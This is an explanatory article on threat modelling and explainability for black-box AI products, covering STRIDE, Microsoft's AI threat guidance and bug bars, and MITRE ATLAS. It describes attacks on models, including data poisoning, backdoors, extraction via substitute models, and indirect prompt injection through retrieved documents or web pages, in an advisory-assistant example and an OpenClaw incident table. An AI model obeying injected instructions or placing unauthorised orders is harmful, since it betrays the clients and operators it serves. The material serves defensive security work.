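# Threat-modelling and explainability tools for black-box AI systems in industry

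## What threat modelling and explanation mean for a black-box AI product

A black-box AI product contains a model whose inputs and outputs people can see, but whose workings are hidden from users and often from developers. A bank's fraud filter can be one, as can a support assistant that forwards each customer's message to a language model on another company's servers. Product developers, meaning the engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers who build and maintain such products, need to know how someone could attack the product, how it could fail, and why it gave a particular output for a particular input.

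Threat modelling is the established way to address attacks and failures. A team writes down what the system must protect, what could go wrong and how the team will respond, ideally before the product ships. Explainers are methods that a developer applies to a finished model to account for its outputs, for instance by scoring how much each part of the input contributed. Threat modelling grew out of software security in the late 1990s, and most explainers date from machine-learning research of the 2010s. How much either can help with a given product depends heavily on how much of the model the team can access.

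### Two reasons a model is a black box

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, distinguishes models that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from models that are proprietary. Most deep neural networks are too complicated. A company can have all of a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and still be unable to tell from them how the network reaches a decision. A short scoring formula that a vendor refuses to disclose is only proprietary, because anyone could follow it once they saw it.

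A contract, a regulator or a more forthcoming supplier can make a proprietary model available for inspection, but none of them makes a deep network understandable. A product that runs on a hosted language model usually has both problems. Auditors call such a model closed-weight, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as accessible to outsiders only through a programming interface (API) or something similar.

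### What a product team can reach

Access comes in degrees. In the table below each row keeps the tools of the rows above it and adds some.

| The team can reach | What it can then do |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Change an input and compare the answers; search for a small change that flips the answer; train a simple imitation of the model on its answers |
| Outputs with scores | Measure how far each part of the input moves the score, as LIME and SHAP, two widely used explainers, do |
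| Gradients | Compute attributions from the model's own sensitivities; search directly for inputs that fool it |
| Full weights and training data | Trace an output to training examples; probe internal activations; compare weights between versions; check for backdoors |

A score is the model's numerical confidence, such as a 0.83 probability of fraud. For a language model, the equivalent is the log-probability of each word fragment. Scores reveal small effects that a label alone hides. A developer who deletes one field from a transaction and still gets "fraud" learns little, but a drop from 0.83 to 0.61 shows that the field affected the score. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as each input number changes. Calculating it exactly requires working backwards through the model's internals, which an ordinary API does not allow. Teams that download an open-weight model fall between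 the last two rows because they have weights and gradients but usually no training data.

Researchers often divide access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they define grey-box differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) use it for a company that deploys someone else's model and has the logs, prompts and document store, but not the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for a limited view of the model itself, such as log-probabilities or some activations, and reserves gradients for white-box access. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use it for attackers, for example one who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. The same firm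 can therefore have grey-box access under one definition and black-box access under another, so it is safer to ask exactly what the team has access to.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show how much an investigator's access to a system affects what they can establish. A financial advisory firm runs an assistant on a third-party language model. Over several weeks the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and finally it triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can match its logs against the prompts and retrieved documents, and replay the components it controls. The supplier can check whether somebody poisoned the fine-tuning data. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to reason from a substitute model, with much lower confidence. They also note that the supplier may update the model without notice, a problem for any team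 using a hosted model, because the earlier behaviour can then no longer be reproduced. An explanation computed before the update may describe a model that is no longer in use.

### Threat modelling in four questions

Threat modelling mainly requires a team to know its own product, so it still works when the team can't see inside the model. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) organises the work around four questions. Adam Shostack, a security consultant who earlier ran the threat-modelling process at Microsoft, refined their wording between 2006 and 2014.

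The question "What are we working on?" keeps the team focused on the part it is changing. Shostack prefers it to "What are we building?", which he thinks brings in everything already built and leads the team to revisit old decisions endlessly. For an AI product, the answer might be "we are letting the assistant place orders", with a sketch of the parts involved.

The question "What can go wrong?" omits the word "threat" so that people without security training can answer it and nobody has to argue about terminology. In answer to "What are we going to do about it?", a team can reduce a risk, eliminate it by changing the design, transfer it to someone else, or accept it. With a black-box model, changing the design is often the strongest option because the team cannot repair the model but can decide what its output is allowed to trigger.

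"Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, had found threats and had filed the bugs. It later came to cover whether the work was effective and efficient. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by a group of practitioners, this last question has become "Did we do a good enough job?" Shostack sees how the new wording helps beginners but thinks it draws attention away from the long term.

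### One diagram and six classes of threat

Teams commonly answer the opening question with a data flow diagram. Shostack's 2008 workshop paper, *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, describes its four elements: external entities (things outside the team's control), processes (running code), data stores (data at rest) and data flows (arrows connecting the other elements). Microsoft's engineers added trust boundaries, which are dotted lines between parts that run at different privilege levels. Data that crosses a trust boundary is suspect and probably needs checking.

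In a simple diagram of the advisory firm's assistant, an arrow runs from a rectangle, representing the client, to a circle, representing the firm's assistant application. The application reads from two data stores, one with reference documents and one with past conversations. It sends a prompt to the supplier's model and receives text back, and it can send an order to a second circle, the transaction tool. One trust boundary separates the client from the application, and another separates the application from the supplier. A third, which is easy to forget, belongs around the reference documents if outsiders can write any of them.

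The team then checks each element against STRIDE, a list of six threat classes. The definitions here follow Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, the company's current general guidance.

| Class | Meaning | In the advisory product |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | A stranger logs in as a client and asks for a transfer |
| Tampering | Changing data without authority | Someone plants a false entry about a fund in the reference documents |
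| Repudiation | Acting, then denying it | A client disputes an order and the firm kept no record of the conversation |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to the wrong people | The assistant quotes one client's history to another |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | Automated queries use up the firm's quota with the supplier |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A client's message gets the assistant to place an order past the policy checks |

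The STRIDE list dates from April 1, 1999, when Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) set out all six classes for Microsoft's product teams in a memo, *The threats to our products*, with "repudiability" where later versions have "repudiation". Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE* confirms the date and adds that the memo appeared in an internal journal and stayed out of public view for more than a decade. That may be why some later sources give a later date, such as Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), who say in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* that Microsoft introduced the list in 2008.

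In the version that Microsoft's engineers later called STRIDE per element, the threat classes that apply depend on the kind of element. All six apply to a process. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to a data flow or a data store (plus repudiation, if the store is a log), and only spoofing and repudiation apply to an external entity. A hosted model looks like a process because it is code, but it is also outside the team's control, which makes it an external entity. A team that draws it as an external entity and follows the mapping literally will never ask whether the model could leak data. Drawing it as a process is more cautious, even though nobody on the team can see inside it.

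Shostack also reports that the mapping came from an analysis of vulnerabilities in conventional software, weighted towards those for which Microsoft issues updates, and he does not claim that it is universally valid. Microsoft recommends STRIDE for novices but warns that it is no substitute for thinking like an attacker. Shostack had already written that many engineers found the advice to think like an attacker meaningless and were reluctant to admit it. A fixed list such as STRIDE at least gives those engineers a place to start.

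Customers cannot learn from any list what is on the supplier's side of the boundary. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025), in *Publish Your Threat Models!*, argue that vendors should publish their threat models, because a customer who integrates a black-box component without one has to add defences that may duplicate what the component already does. They count Meta's account of its Private Processing service for AI among the early examples.

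### Attacks on the model itself

Machine-learning models also have weaknesses that come from how they learn. Six attacks come up repeatedly in this field. Their definitions here follow Vassilev and colleagues, except where noted.

- Evasion: the attacker alters an input, often imperceptibly, so that a deployed model gives the wrong answer.
- Data poisoning: the attacker inserts or modifies part of the training data so that the model later misbehaves; many writers include the reference documents that a deployed model consults.
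- Model inversion: the attacker works back from a model's outputs to sensitive features of its training data (the nearest entry in the NIST glossary is "data reconstruction").
- Membership inference: the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data.
- Model extraction: the attacker recovers details of a model's architecture or parameters.
- Prompt injection: the attacker places text in a language model's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the application's designer.

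Prompt injection can be direct, when the user types the injected text, or indirect, when the application retrieves a web page or document that contains it. In the advisory firm's diagram, indirect injection enters through the reference documents, across the boundary that is easy to forget.

Some of these attacks fit STRIDE well enough. Poisoning is tampering, and membership inference is a form of information disclosure. Evasion fits badly because the attacker only submits an input, which they are allowed to do.

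Keeping a model's details secret gives limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues note that deep networks remain vulnerable to evasion even when the attacker sees only labels or confidence scores. An attacker can query the model repeatedly to estimate which input changes affect the output, or can craft a deceptive input on their own model and transfer it to the target. An outside attacker may therefore see about as much of a hosted model as the team that built its product on it.

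### Explainers, and models that need none

To explain an output, most explainers for closed models query the model on many altered copies of the input and summarise how the answers change. The summary may be a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. For example, the transaction amount might add 0.3 to a fraud score and the merchant's country 0.2. A counterfactual explanation instead names a small change that would have altered the output, such as "below 400 euros, the filter would have let this payment through".

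In each case the explanation is separate from the model. Rudin's central objection is that an explanation, in the common usage, is a second model that reproduces most of what the black box does. At least for high-stakes decisions, she recommends models that people can read by design, such as a points table with eight rows, where the reader follows the actual calculation. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, still prefer such models where they are feasible. They concede that language models and other large general-purpose models have no known readable version, so explainers are often the only tools available.

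Because the explanation is separate from the model, it can be wrong about what the model does. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model's behaviour, and plausibility is how convincing a person finds it. Suppose a credit model relies on postcode, but an explainer reports that it relied on income. A loan officer will probably accept this plausible but unfaithful explanation, because income is what a loan officer would look at. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If an explainer correctly reports that an image classifier recognised a wolf by the snow behind it, the report sounds like a malfunction of the explainer, although the fault is in the classifier.

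People judge an explanation's plausibility against their own expectations, without reference to the model. Checking that an imitation gives the same answers as the original also does little to show that it explains the original correctly. If income and postcode are correlated in the data, an imitation that uses income can agree almost every time with a model that uses postcode, yet misstate the reason for its answers. Moshkovitz and colleagues call faithfulness necessary in most cases but insufficient, since a correct explanation may be too coarse to act on. They also cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

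### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted evaluations of explanation methods into three types, which the field still uses. In application-grounded evaluation, people use the explanations in their own jobs. For example, fraud analysts review real alerts with and without explanations, and the experimenter measures their decisions. Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simpler task, such as asking lay volunteers to predict a model's output from its explanation. In functionally-grounded evaluation, a program computes a proxy for quality without human participants, such as how far the model's score falls when the program deletes the inputs that the explainer ranked highest.

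Evaluations become cheaper but less relevant to a product from the first level to the third. A deletion test can show that an explainer is unfaithful, but not that an analyst who sees the explanation will catch more fraud. A volunteer study can show that people understand an explanation or only that they like it, depending on the task they are given.

Machine-learning researchers mostly evaluate explanations without user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. By that count, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. These percentages are approximate, since the model's answers agreed with a manual check on 88% of the 25 answers checked. They also exclude papers from human-computer interaction venues, where user studies are more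 common.

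## Microsoft's threat-modelling guidance for AI, 2019 to 2026

In November 2019 a Microsoft working group extended the company's threat-modelling practice to machine learning. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh et al., 2019) is written for security design reviews of products built around a model and products that only call one. Security engineers and data scientists seldom share skills, so the group wanted them to be able to discuss an attack without learning each other's jobs. The document provides review questions for both groups, followed by a list of eleven threats, mainly for the data scientists who would have to build the defences.

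### Three groups of review questions

Marshall and colleagues start with training data, telling teams to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the data and its supplier. The data store and the machines that host it therefore belong in the threat model. They also ask how a team would notice poisoned data, whether it trains on what users type in, and whether it can go back to an earlier version of the model. In 2019 they considered data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, because there were no standard ways to detect it and teams depended on uncurated public data.

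The next questions concern harmful actions online or in the physical world. For example, a team works out what it would take to make the model lock out legitimate users, or what trolling would look like in its product.

The last group covers dependencies, including purchased models, data suppliers and the interfaces that other companies build on top of the product. Many attacks begin with legitimate access to an API. A partner with a valid account could build its own front end for a facial-recognition service and use it to produce deepfakes, so the team needs to know how quickly it can revoke that partner's access.

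How many of these questions a team can answer depends on how it gets its model. In *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack later sorted users of language models into those who train a model, operate somebody else's or call one through an API. A team that only calls a model cannot monitor the training data or restore an earlier version, so it cannot answer many of the questions in the first group. It can still say how it would discover wrong outputs when nothing had reported an error, which is one of the best questions in that group.

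### The eleven threats

Each entry in the list has a description, mitigations and a "traditional parallel", meaning a conventional problem that a security engineer will already know. All but one also have a severity.

| Threat | Conventional parallel | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adversarial perturbation (evasion) | Remote elevation of privilege if the attacker chooses the wrong answer; temporary denial of service if the attack causes random errors or lowers confidence | Critical or Important |
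| 2. Data poisoning | Trojaned machine on the network if targeted; denial of service if indiscriminate | Critical or Important |
| 3. Model inversion | Covert information disclosure | Important; Critical for sensitive or personal data |
| 4. Membership inference | Data privacy | None |
| 5. Model stealing | Read-only tampering, or information disclosure | Important for security-sensitive models, otherwise Moderate |
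| 6. Reprogramming a model for a task its maker did not intend | Account abuse | Important to Critical |
| 7. Adversarial examples in the physical world | Elevation of privilege; remote code execution | Critical |
| 8. Malicious provider recovers training data | Targeted information disclosure | Important for personal data, otherwise Moderate |
| 9. Attack on the model supply chain | Compromised third-party component | Critical |
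| 10. Backdoored model from an outside trainer | Compromised security component or update mechanism | Critical |
| 11. Flaws in the software around the model | Compromised open-source component; web server flaw | Up to Critical |

In targeted data poisoning, the attacker wants the model to get particular cases wrong. Marshall and colleagues give the example of an attacker who submits a legitimate antivirus program as malware. If the service trains on such submissions, its next model may classify the program as malicious, and customers lose their protection. They recommend checking the distribution of the training data every day and raising an alert when it shifts. They also list methods that limit the damage from bad records, including bagging, which trains several models on different random samples and combines their votes, and reject-on-negative-impact, which discards training examples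 that make the model worse. They compare targeted poisoning to a trojaned machine through which an intruder stays on the network, and rate it Critical. They rate indiscriminate poisoning, which only degrades the model, as Important.

Marshall and colleagues assign no severity to membership inference, in which an attacker determines whether a person's record was in the training data. The attack matters when membership is itself revealing, as when every training record belongs to a patient with the same disease. The proposed mitigation is differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that no single record has much influence on the result. Marshall and colleagues admit that the field was still young at Microsoft and recommend investing in research. They classify the threat as a privacy issue, so a privacy team would lead any response. Their example is weak because the researchers predicted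 a patient's main medical procedure from age, gender and hospital, which is closer to inferring an attribute of a person than to membership inference.

A team that rents its model can't apply several of the mitigations, such as retraining on adversarial examples or changing the architecture, because they require control over training. The list also leaves out prompt injection, which is unsurprising for 2019. Reprogramming is the closest entry, but Marshall and colleagues treat it as abuse by an account holder, which they would stop by closing the account.

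### How the bug bar turns a finding into a decision

Microsoft uses a bug bar, a table in which teams look up the severity of a security flaw, to decide which findings to fix. According to Sullivan (2010), in *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010*, it replaced a system in which teams scored each flaw from 1 to 10 on five scales, such as damage potential and discoverability, and averaged the scores. In Sullivan's example, a developer and a tester rate the same database flaw. The developer's average is 3.8, and the developer would probably have let the flaw ship. The tester, who knows that automated tools can exploit it, gets an average of 10.0. Both describe the potential damage in the same words, but the developer scores it 5 and the tester scores it 10.

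To rate a flaw with the bug bar, the person filing it picks a STRIDE class, says whether the flaw is in client or server code, and picks the description that fits its scope. The bug bar's table then determines the severity. On a server, a flaw that gives extra privileges to any anonymous remote user is Critical, and one that requires the attacker to log in first is Important. Teams could raise the severity but not lower it, and they had to fix everything above Low before release, however close the release was.

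Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) also wrote a machine-learning supplement to the bug bar, limited to malicious behaviour. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles vulnerability reports, published its own classification in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). It introduced three categories: manipulating a single response, manipulating the model during training, and inferring confidential information from a model's answers. A wrong answer counts as a vulnerability only if an attacker can cause it consistently by altering valid inputs and it has a demonstrable effect on security.

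Suppose somebody plants an instruction in the reference documents of the financial advisory firm from the previous section. In Microsoft's current classification, the severity depends on what the instruction achieves:

- If the assistant sends another client's history to the attacker without anyone clicking anything, the flaw is Critical.
- If a client has to click a link first, it is Important.
- If the assistant only changes its advice, the flaw is a "content-related issue", which Microsoft assesses separately and to which the table assigns no severity.

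The last outcome includes steering clients towards a fraudulent fund, which may be the worst thing that could happen to this firm. In 2023 Microsoft had said it would rate a manipulated response more severely if other users saw it. A company that copies the current table would need to add a row for its own case. Microsoft's training page *Prioritize security issues* tells organisations to follow their own bug bar.

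The new table also settles some questions that the 2019 list left open. Membership inference is now rated Moderate if the training data is confidential and Low otherwise. Stealing a confidential model is rated Critical. Extracting a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model, is out of scope.

### Ninety-six threats for a husky classifier

Microsoft also offers a Threat Modeling Tool, in which a team draws a diagram of its system and gets a list of proposed threats. *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes using the tool on "Husky AI", a small classifier that labels whether an image shows a husky. The diagram covered the whole system, including the training images, the stored model, the notebook used for experiments and the public web interface. The tool proposed 96 threats.

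The blogger calls the list thorough but repetitive and "a bit of an overload", and adds that engineers commonly complain about the noise and the review time. Still, the list highlights issues that people forget. Long lists are hard to avoid when software matches threat classes to parts of a diagram. STRIDE per element, for instance, would also produce 96 threats for any system with four processes, six ordinary data stores and 18 data flows.

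The blogger kept a list of 19 threats and chose nine related to machine learning to test as attacks. The blogger accepted the risk of model theft, because only a file-size limit had prevented them from publishing the model anyway. Poisoning through user uploads didn't apply, because Husky AI does not learn from them. The remaining gaps were that nothing limited how many images an attacker could submit to find one that the classifier got wrong, and that the blogger was unsure whether the system kept any log that could prove who had replaced the model file.

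Perturbation was the only attack the blogger struggled to place in STRIDE. The blogger puts it under spoofing in the main text of the post and under tampering in the appendix, while Marshall and colleagues compare the targeted form to elevation of privilege. The choice affects the severity rating, because a bug-bar lookup starts from the STRIDE class. In Sullivan's sample table, a spoofing flaw can be rated Important at most, but an elevation-of-privilege flaw can be rated Critical. Microsoft's AI classification avoids the problem by giving perturbation its own row.

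### Shostack's objections

Shostack responded to the 2019 guidance within weeks in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He welcomed it and sympathised with the difficulty of the task, but objected to the emphasis on review, because a long list of review questions implies that a security adviser arrives just before launch. He suggested putting the questions in the future tense, so that "how would you know?" becomes "how will you know?" He also added a question that only makes sense early in a project, asking what the team will do to bring each new data source on board.

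That seems right to me in substance, though a design review need not come last.

 Several of the questions assume a data pipeline that already exists, and by then changing it is expensive.

Shostack was also puzzled by the call to change how teams view trust boundaries. As far as he could tell, it meant checking where the training data comes from and noting the boundaries there, which is ordinary good practice. The dispute is mostly about wording. A team used to conventional software has to add training data to its diagrams, but the boundary around it works like any other.

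Shostack's complaint about missing diagrams matters more in practice. A companion document, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, describes an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image so that a normal scan is classified as abnormal, and says the attack needs no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and disagreed, because someone who has altered a copy of the image still needs permission to write it back to the hospital's image store. Without a diagram, a team could put its effort into hardening the model when the better defence is access control on the store.

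He found very little about bias, and noticed that three of the eight questions on customer harm concerned trolling or bad publicity. He attributed that to Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into posting abuse in 2016. He also doubted that analysts using STRIDE would discover perturbation attacks without special training, which fits the Husky AI author's trouble classifying them.

Microsoft's recommendations have since moved towards his position on timing. In a February 2026 post on its development process for AI, Microsoft describes security staff and engineers writing requirements and "threat modeling together".

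### The 2026 post

Later that month Microsoft published *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* on its security blog, with new guidance for generative models and for agents that act through tools. Microsoft also lists it as *Threat modeling AI applications*. A news digest, *AI Threat Modeling* (2026), dates it to 26 February and credits Scott Christiansen, Alyssa Ofstein and Neil Coles.

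Microsoft names three properties that undermine older methods. First, generative models are nondeterministic. The same input can produce different outputs, so passing a test once proves little, and a team has to consider a range of behaviour. Second, the models are biased towards following instructions, because developers train them to be helpful and they receive data and instructions in a single stream. Third, tools and memory expand the system, so one misread sentence can set off a chain of actions or persist into later sessions.

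Microsoft recommends starting from assets. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), written at Intel, had also proposed this. Besides data, the assets include users' safety, their trust in the outputs, and the integrity of prompts and of an agent's actions. Microsoft thinks teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust. Listing them also forces a team to decide what the system must never do. The advisory firm might decide that its assistant must never place an order without a client's confirmation. A developer can enforce this rule in the transaction tool without changing the model.

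Microsoft also wants teams to treat prompt assembly as a security boundary. Before each call to the model, an application joins its own instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents and the user's message into one text. In a conventional diagram, this step is not shown separately but falls within a single circle. For example, the advisory firm's assistant might save a summary of each conversation. If a planted document influenced one summary, the application will later insert the attacker's text as part of the firm's own records, and nobody will check it because it no longer looks like outside material.

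The suggested defences include marking untrusted text, restricting which tools the model can use, and requiring a person to approve irreversible actions. They allow for the model sometimes misinterpreting text. Because they are built into the application around the model, a team with no access to its internals can adopt nearly all of them, which was not true of the 2019 mitigations.

Microsoft also counts accidents as threats. Users may overestimate what a system can do, apply its answers outside the context it was built for, or rely on wrong answers because the design makes errors hard to spot. The 2019 bug bar would not cover a client who loses money on confident but mistaken advice. Microsoft says teams need explainability tools to understand and trust AI decisions, but does not name one or explain how such tools would reduce overreliance.

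### Should impact alone set priority?

Teams have traditionally ranked risks by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft argues that this fails at very large scale, because a low likelihood makes a severe risk look negligible. It proposes prioritizing risks by impact and using likelihood to shape the response.

The arithmetic behind the worry is correct. At 3 billion interactions a day, a one-in-a-million failure occurs 3,000 times a day. At 40,000 interactions a day, which would be a lot for an advisory firm, the same failure occurs about once every 25 days. So the argument is strongest for companies of Microsoft's size.

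The trouble comes from dismissing any threat with a small probability, and from using coarse scales that rate both one in a million and one in a billion as "low". Multiplication is less clearly to blame, because multiplying every threat by the same 3 billion interactions doesn't change their order. Attackers are a better reason to distrust likelihood, because a failure that affects one ordinary message in a million may affect every message from someone who has found the wording that triggers it.

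The choice of rule can change a ranking completely. Microsoft's separate guidance on assessing AI risks includes a starter matrix that rates five types of attack. The last column below is the product of each attack's ratings, with low, medium and high scored as 1, 2 and 3.

| Attack | Likelihood | Impact | Likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | High | Medium | 6 |
| Inversion | Medium | High | 6 |
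| Inference | Medium | Medium | 4 |
| Extraction | High | Low | 3 |
| Poisoning | Low | High | 3 |

Poisoning ranks joint last when the ratings are multiplied together, but joint first when threats are ranked by impact. A team that follows the 2026 post would work on poisoning before evasion, even though Microsoft rates evasion as likelier and easier to exploit in its own matrix.

Impact-first ranking also produces ties. The advisory firm could have a dozen threats that end in stolen money or leaked client records, and Microsoft says only that each needs attention and an explicit response plan. In practice the team will have to break ties by likelihood or by ease of exploitation, which is also a factor in Microsoft's bug bar. The team can also start with controls that deal with several threats at once. Removing the assistant's permission to place orders eliminates every threat that ends in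 an unauthorised order, however the attacker got in. If no defence is good enough, Microsoft advises rethinking the feature.

Microsoft suggests that rare but severe failures may rely on human review and that frequent ones need automated controls. But reviewing 3,000 cases a day at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, or more than 60 people working full time. Somebody also has to find those cases among 3 billion interactions, and a detector that wrongly flags one interaction in a thousand would raise about 3 million false alarms a day. A team should choose its response based on how many cases it expects per day, rather than the failure rate per interaction.

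### Evidence that the guidance helps

Microsoft surveyed 28 businesses, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, so there was clearly demand for guidance. However, none of these Microsoft documents reports that teams using the guidance find more threats, or more serious ones, than teams without it. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a later page that condenses the 2026 advice, lists signs of success, such as teams finding misuse through their logs before users report it, but gives no results. Sullivan wrote in 2010 that Microsoft's wider development process had been proven to reduce vulnerabilities, but he gave no figures and was writing about conventional software. The Husky AI post is one person's account of one small system. It does not compare the 96 proposals with a list drawn up without the tool, so it is better evidence of the effort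 of sorting them than of what they add.

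## MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems

STRIDE gives a team six broad classes of threat, but the team must work out which attacks belong in each. MITRE ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, is a free public catalogue of specific attacks on AI systems, with defences and worked examples. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, maintains it with help from companies and universities.

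The catalogue began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE published with contributions from 11 organisations. Microsoft says in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) that it meant the matrix for security analysts, who generally regarded attacks on machine learning as a problem for the future. The matrix has the same layout as ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, so analysts did not have to learn a new one. Its first entries were attacks that Microsoft and MITRE had vetted as effective against production systems. Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* dates the second version and the name ATLAS to spring 2021.

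### Tactics, techniques and case studies

In ATLAS, a tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage of an attack, such as gaining a foothold or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and many techniques have sub-techniques. The catalogue also contains mitigations, which are defences matched to techniques, and case studies, which break an attack into steps and name the technique used in each.

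Release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) data has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, because an intruder who steals passwords or moves between servers does much the same thing whether or not the target is a model. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers the ways an attacker can query or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a substitute model or crafting deceptive inputs.

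*What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, by the training company CyberDefenders, describes a 2020 exercise by Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The team targeted an internal model that approved or denied requests for cloud resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy got wrong, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have denied. Querying the model falls under AI Model Access, and building the copy falls under AI Attack Staging.

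A technique can belong to several tactics. Evade AI Model, the ATLAS entry for evasion, comes under Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact, because an attacker might use it to get past a face-recognition login, slip malware past a detector, or make a product give wrong answers. ATLAS would have made perturbation easier to classify for the Husky AI blogger, who put it under two different STRIDE classes.

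### What a team still has to do itself

ATLAS mainly helps answer "What can go wrong?", one of Shostack's four questions, and its mitigations help answer another, "What are we going to do about it?" It has no procedure for diagramming a system, placing trust boundaries or deciding which parts matter most. Without a diagram, a team has no good way to tell which of the matrix's hundred or so techniques apply to its system.

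*Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft from the community behind the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, combines the catalogue with data flow diagrams and starts with a list of the components in scope. Other projects, such as ThreatFinderAI, build a tool around the catalogue. CyberDefenders suggests going through the matrix tactic by tactic and asking what an attacker could do with the access the system gives them. For instance, a public API can expose a model to extraction, and retraining a model on user submissions can expose it to poisoning.

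The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) mainly values ATLAS for its vocabulary. It found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Even so, it placed ATLAS in the "Assess" ring of its Technology Radar, which is for things worth exploring and ranks below "Trial" and "Adopt".

### How much evidence there is for each technique

In September 2025, with data version 5.0.0, MITRE began to grade techniques by the evidence for their use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of maturity:

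- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: the technique has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used the technique in a real incident.

A team with one afternoon for threat modelling cannot examine every technique and its variants, but it can start with those marked Realized and Demonstrated, which have worked outside a laboratory. The team can also cite the levels as some evidence for its likelihood estimates, rather than giving a bare rating of "low" or "medium".

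However, a single incident is enough for Realized, so the level does not show how often an attack happens or how much damage it does. An attack can also be Realized against one kind of product and untested against another. A sub-technique can have a different level from its parent technique. For example, MITRE marks Acquire Public AI Artifacts as Realized but its sub-technique for datasets as only Demonstrated. A team that filters by maturity should therefore use the sub-technique's level where there is one.

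### Growth since 2021

According to MITRE's release notes *October 2021* (2021), ATLAS then had 30 techniques and 15 case studies. The table shows how it has grown since version 5.0.0.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0.0, September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.1.0, November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| 2026.05, May 2026 | 16 | 101 | about 69 | 35 | 57 |

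The top row comes from MITRE's own update page, and the November figures come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's changelog. For May 2026, *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived extract of MITRE's data file, lists 101 techniques, while CyberDefenders gives 57 case studies and about 170 techniques and sub-techniques combined. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, also gives 57 case studies, along with the 35 mitigations. Its "170 techniques" include sub-techniques, so anyone comparing totals from different pages needs to check what each one counts.

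ATLAS gained 36 techniques in the four years to September 2025 and 35 in the eight months after that. Much of the recent growth concerns language models and agents, including all 15 techniques and sub-techniques new in version 5.0.0. MITRE developed the agent entries in that release with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a wider effort, the Secure AI project, which MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. The paper credits the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The project's 16 named contributors include five banks and several security vendors. These counts partly reflect how many contributors there were, so they are a poor measure of whether attacks are becoming more common.

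The project team also added a maturity filter to the ATLAS website and moved the catalogue to monthly releases. A threat model based on ATLAS should now include the release number, because new releases can change existing entries as well as add new ones. For example, version 5.0.0 renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The division between MITRE's two catalogues also became less clear in October 2026, when ATT&CK gained AI-focused techniques of its own, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

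### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw can act on a user's computer and in their accounts without continuous supervision. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four incidents involving OpenClaw, six days after the last one.

| Date | What researchers found or demonstrated |
|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of control interfaces were open to the internet and exposed credentials for connected services |
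| 26 January | A harmful add-on from a public registry could run code on a user's computer |
| 1 February | One click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the computer |
| 3 February | Hidden instructions on a web page could put the agent under an attacker's lasting remote control |

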